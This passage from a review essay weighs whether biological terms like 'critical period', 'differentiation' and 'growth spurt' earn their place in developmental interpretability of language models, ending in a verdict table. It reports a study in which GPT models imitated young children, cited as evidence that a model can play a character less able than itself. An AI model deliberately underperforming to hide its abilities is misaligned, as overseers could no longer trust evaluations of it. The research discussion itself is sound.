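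This work needed checkpoints and interventions during training. It did not depend on biology, because in any process with a history, one can ask which change came first and whether altering it altered the later one. Evolutionary biology supplied a list of possibilities to check. A structure may be a leftover, a by-product (like the human chin on some accounts), or a step toward something else, as webbing for gliding can come before wings. The last possibility is testable. If a structure is only a step, suppressing it early should prevent the later ability, while removing it after the ability has formed should do little harm.

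### Differentiation, loose critical periods and a growth spurt

"Differentiation" is the clearest case of relabeling. The shared loss already explains why attention heads take on distinct roles, and calling this differentiation leads to no new predictions. The word can be harmless as plain description. Parley, for example, uses "functional differentiation" to mean that early layers handle nearby words and later layers handle a wider context, and draws no conclusion about cells.

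The term could be more useful if someone used it to predict something that doesn't follow from the observation that heads specialize. Cells usually become harder to redirect as they specialize, so one might expect a head's role to become harder to change the longer it has been specialized, even at a constant learning rate. A researcher could test this by taking checkpoints from before and after a head specializes, training copies on data that rewards a different role, and measuring how long the change takes.

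Loose uses of "critical period" leave out the comparison between early and late experience. In *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Kendiukhov (2025) applies the term to stretches of training in which attention heads specialize quickly. Kendiukhov also says that models become less able to acquire new capabilities as training goes on, but cites a 1997 article on language development in people, not an experiment on networks.

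Kendiukhov also describes a "growth spurt" in the complexity of a language model's output between the simulated ages of one and two, and compares it to a critical period in children. This appears in a discussion of how language models learn, but the finding comes from a study of models that were already trained, *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024). The team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Some prompts stated the child's age, and others opened with a transcript of a real child's speech.

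The simulated children's replies grew noticeably longer and more complex between ages one and two, then leveled off. The models' weights were the same at every "age", so the result shows what a trained model can imitate. Milička and colleagues likewise present it as evidence that a model can play a character less able than itself.

Even the imitation matches real children only partly. Children's utterances keep getting longer until at least age four. GPT-4 also did well, when it played a one-year-old, on one test of understanding false beliefs that three-year-olds often fail. To find a growth spurt in training, a researcher would have to give a model the same prompt at successive checkpoints and measure the complexity of its output.

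### Verdicts on the terms

Critical periods remain the best case for borrowing from biology, because experiments on kittens gave researchers a specific prediction to test in networks. Most of the other successful predictions came from mathematics.

| Term | Expectation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical period | An early deficit does lasting harm and a late one does not | Holds in image networks, partly because of the learning rate schedule; absent from language models' final skills | A testable prediction from biology, with mixed results |
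| Stage | The stretches between plateaus in λ contain real changes | Four of five stages did in each small transformer; related geometry said little about individual circuits in Pythia-1B | A testable but loose prediction from Bayesian statistics |
| Phase transition, strict sense | The later solution has a lower loss and a higher λ | Small autoencoders support it; stages with a falling λ do not fit | A testable prediction from physics and statistics |
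| Phase transition, loose sense | None beyond an S-shaped loss curve | A simple equation gives the same curve | Relabeling |
| Patterning of the induction circuit | Extra weight on induction tokens speeds up the circuit, and zero weight prevents it | Largely held across 16 models | A successful prediction from linear response theory, though knowing the circuit's function was enough to expect it |
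| Patterning in the parentheses task | Added strings favor one rule by raising the other's λ | Both shifts went the right way, but only one by the expected mechanism | The strongest prediction, also from mathematics |
| Morphogen | A small change in the data has a large effect at the right moment | Wang and Murfet have not tested it | An open prediction from biology |
| By-products and leftovers | A finished network can hide what a structure did earlier | Interventions during training revealed a role that 25 finished models did not | A useful idea that requires history but not biology |
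| Body plan | Separately trained networks share a layout | Four seeds agreed, but shared data and architecture could explain it | Relabeling so far |
| Differentiation | Attention heads take on distinct roles | They do, as ordinary training implies | Relabeling |
| Growth spurt | A model's language becomes abruptly more complex during training | The study cited for it used only finished models | Unsupported |
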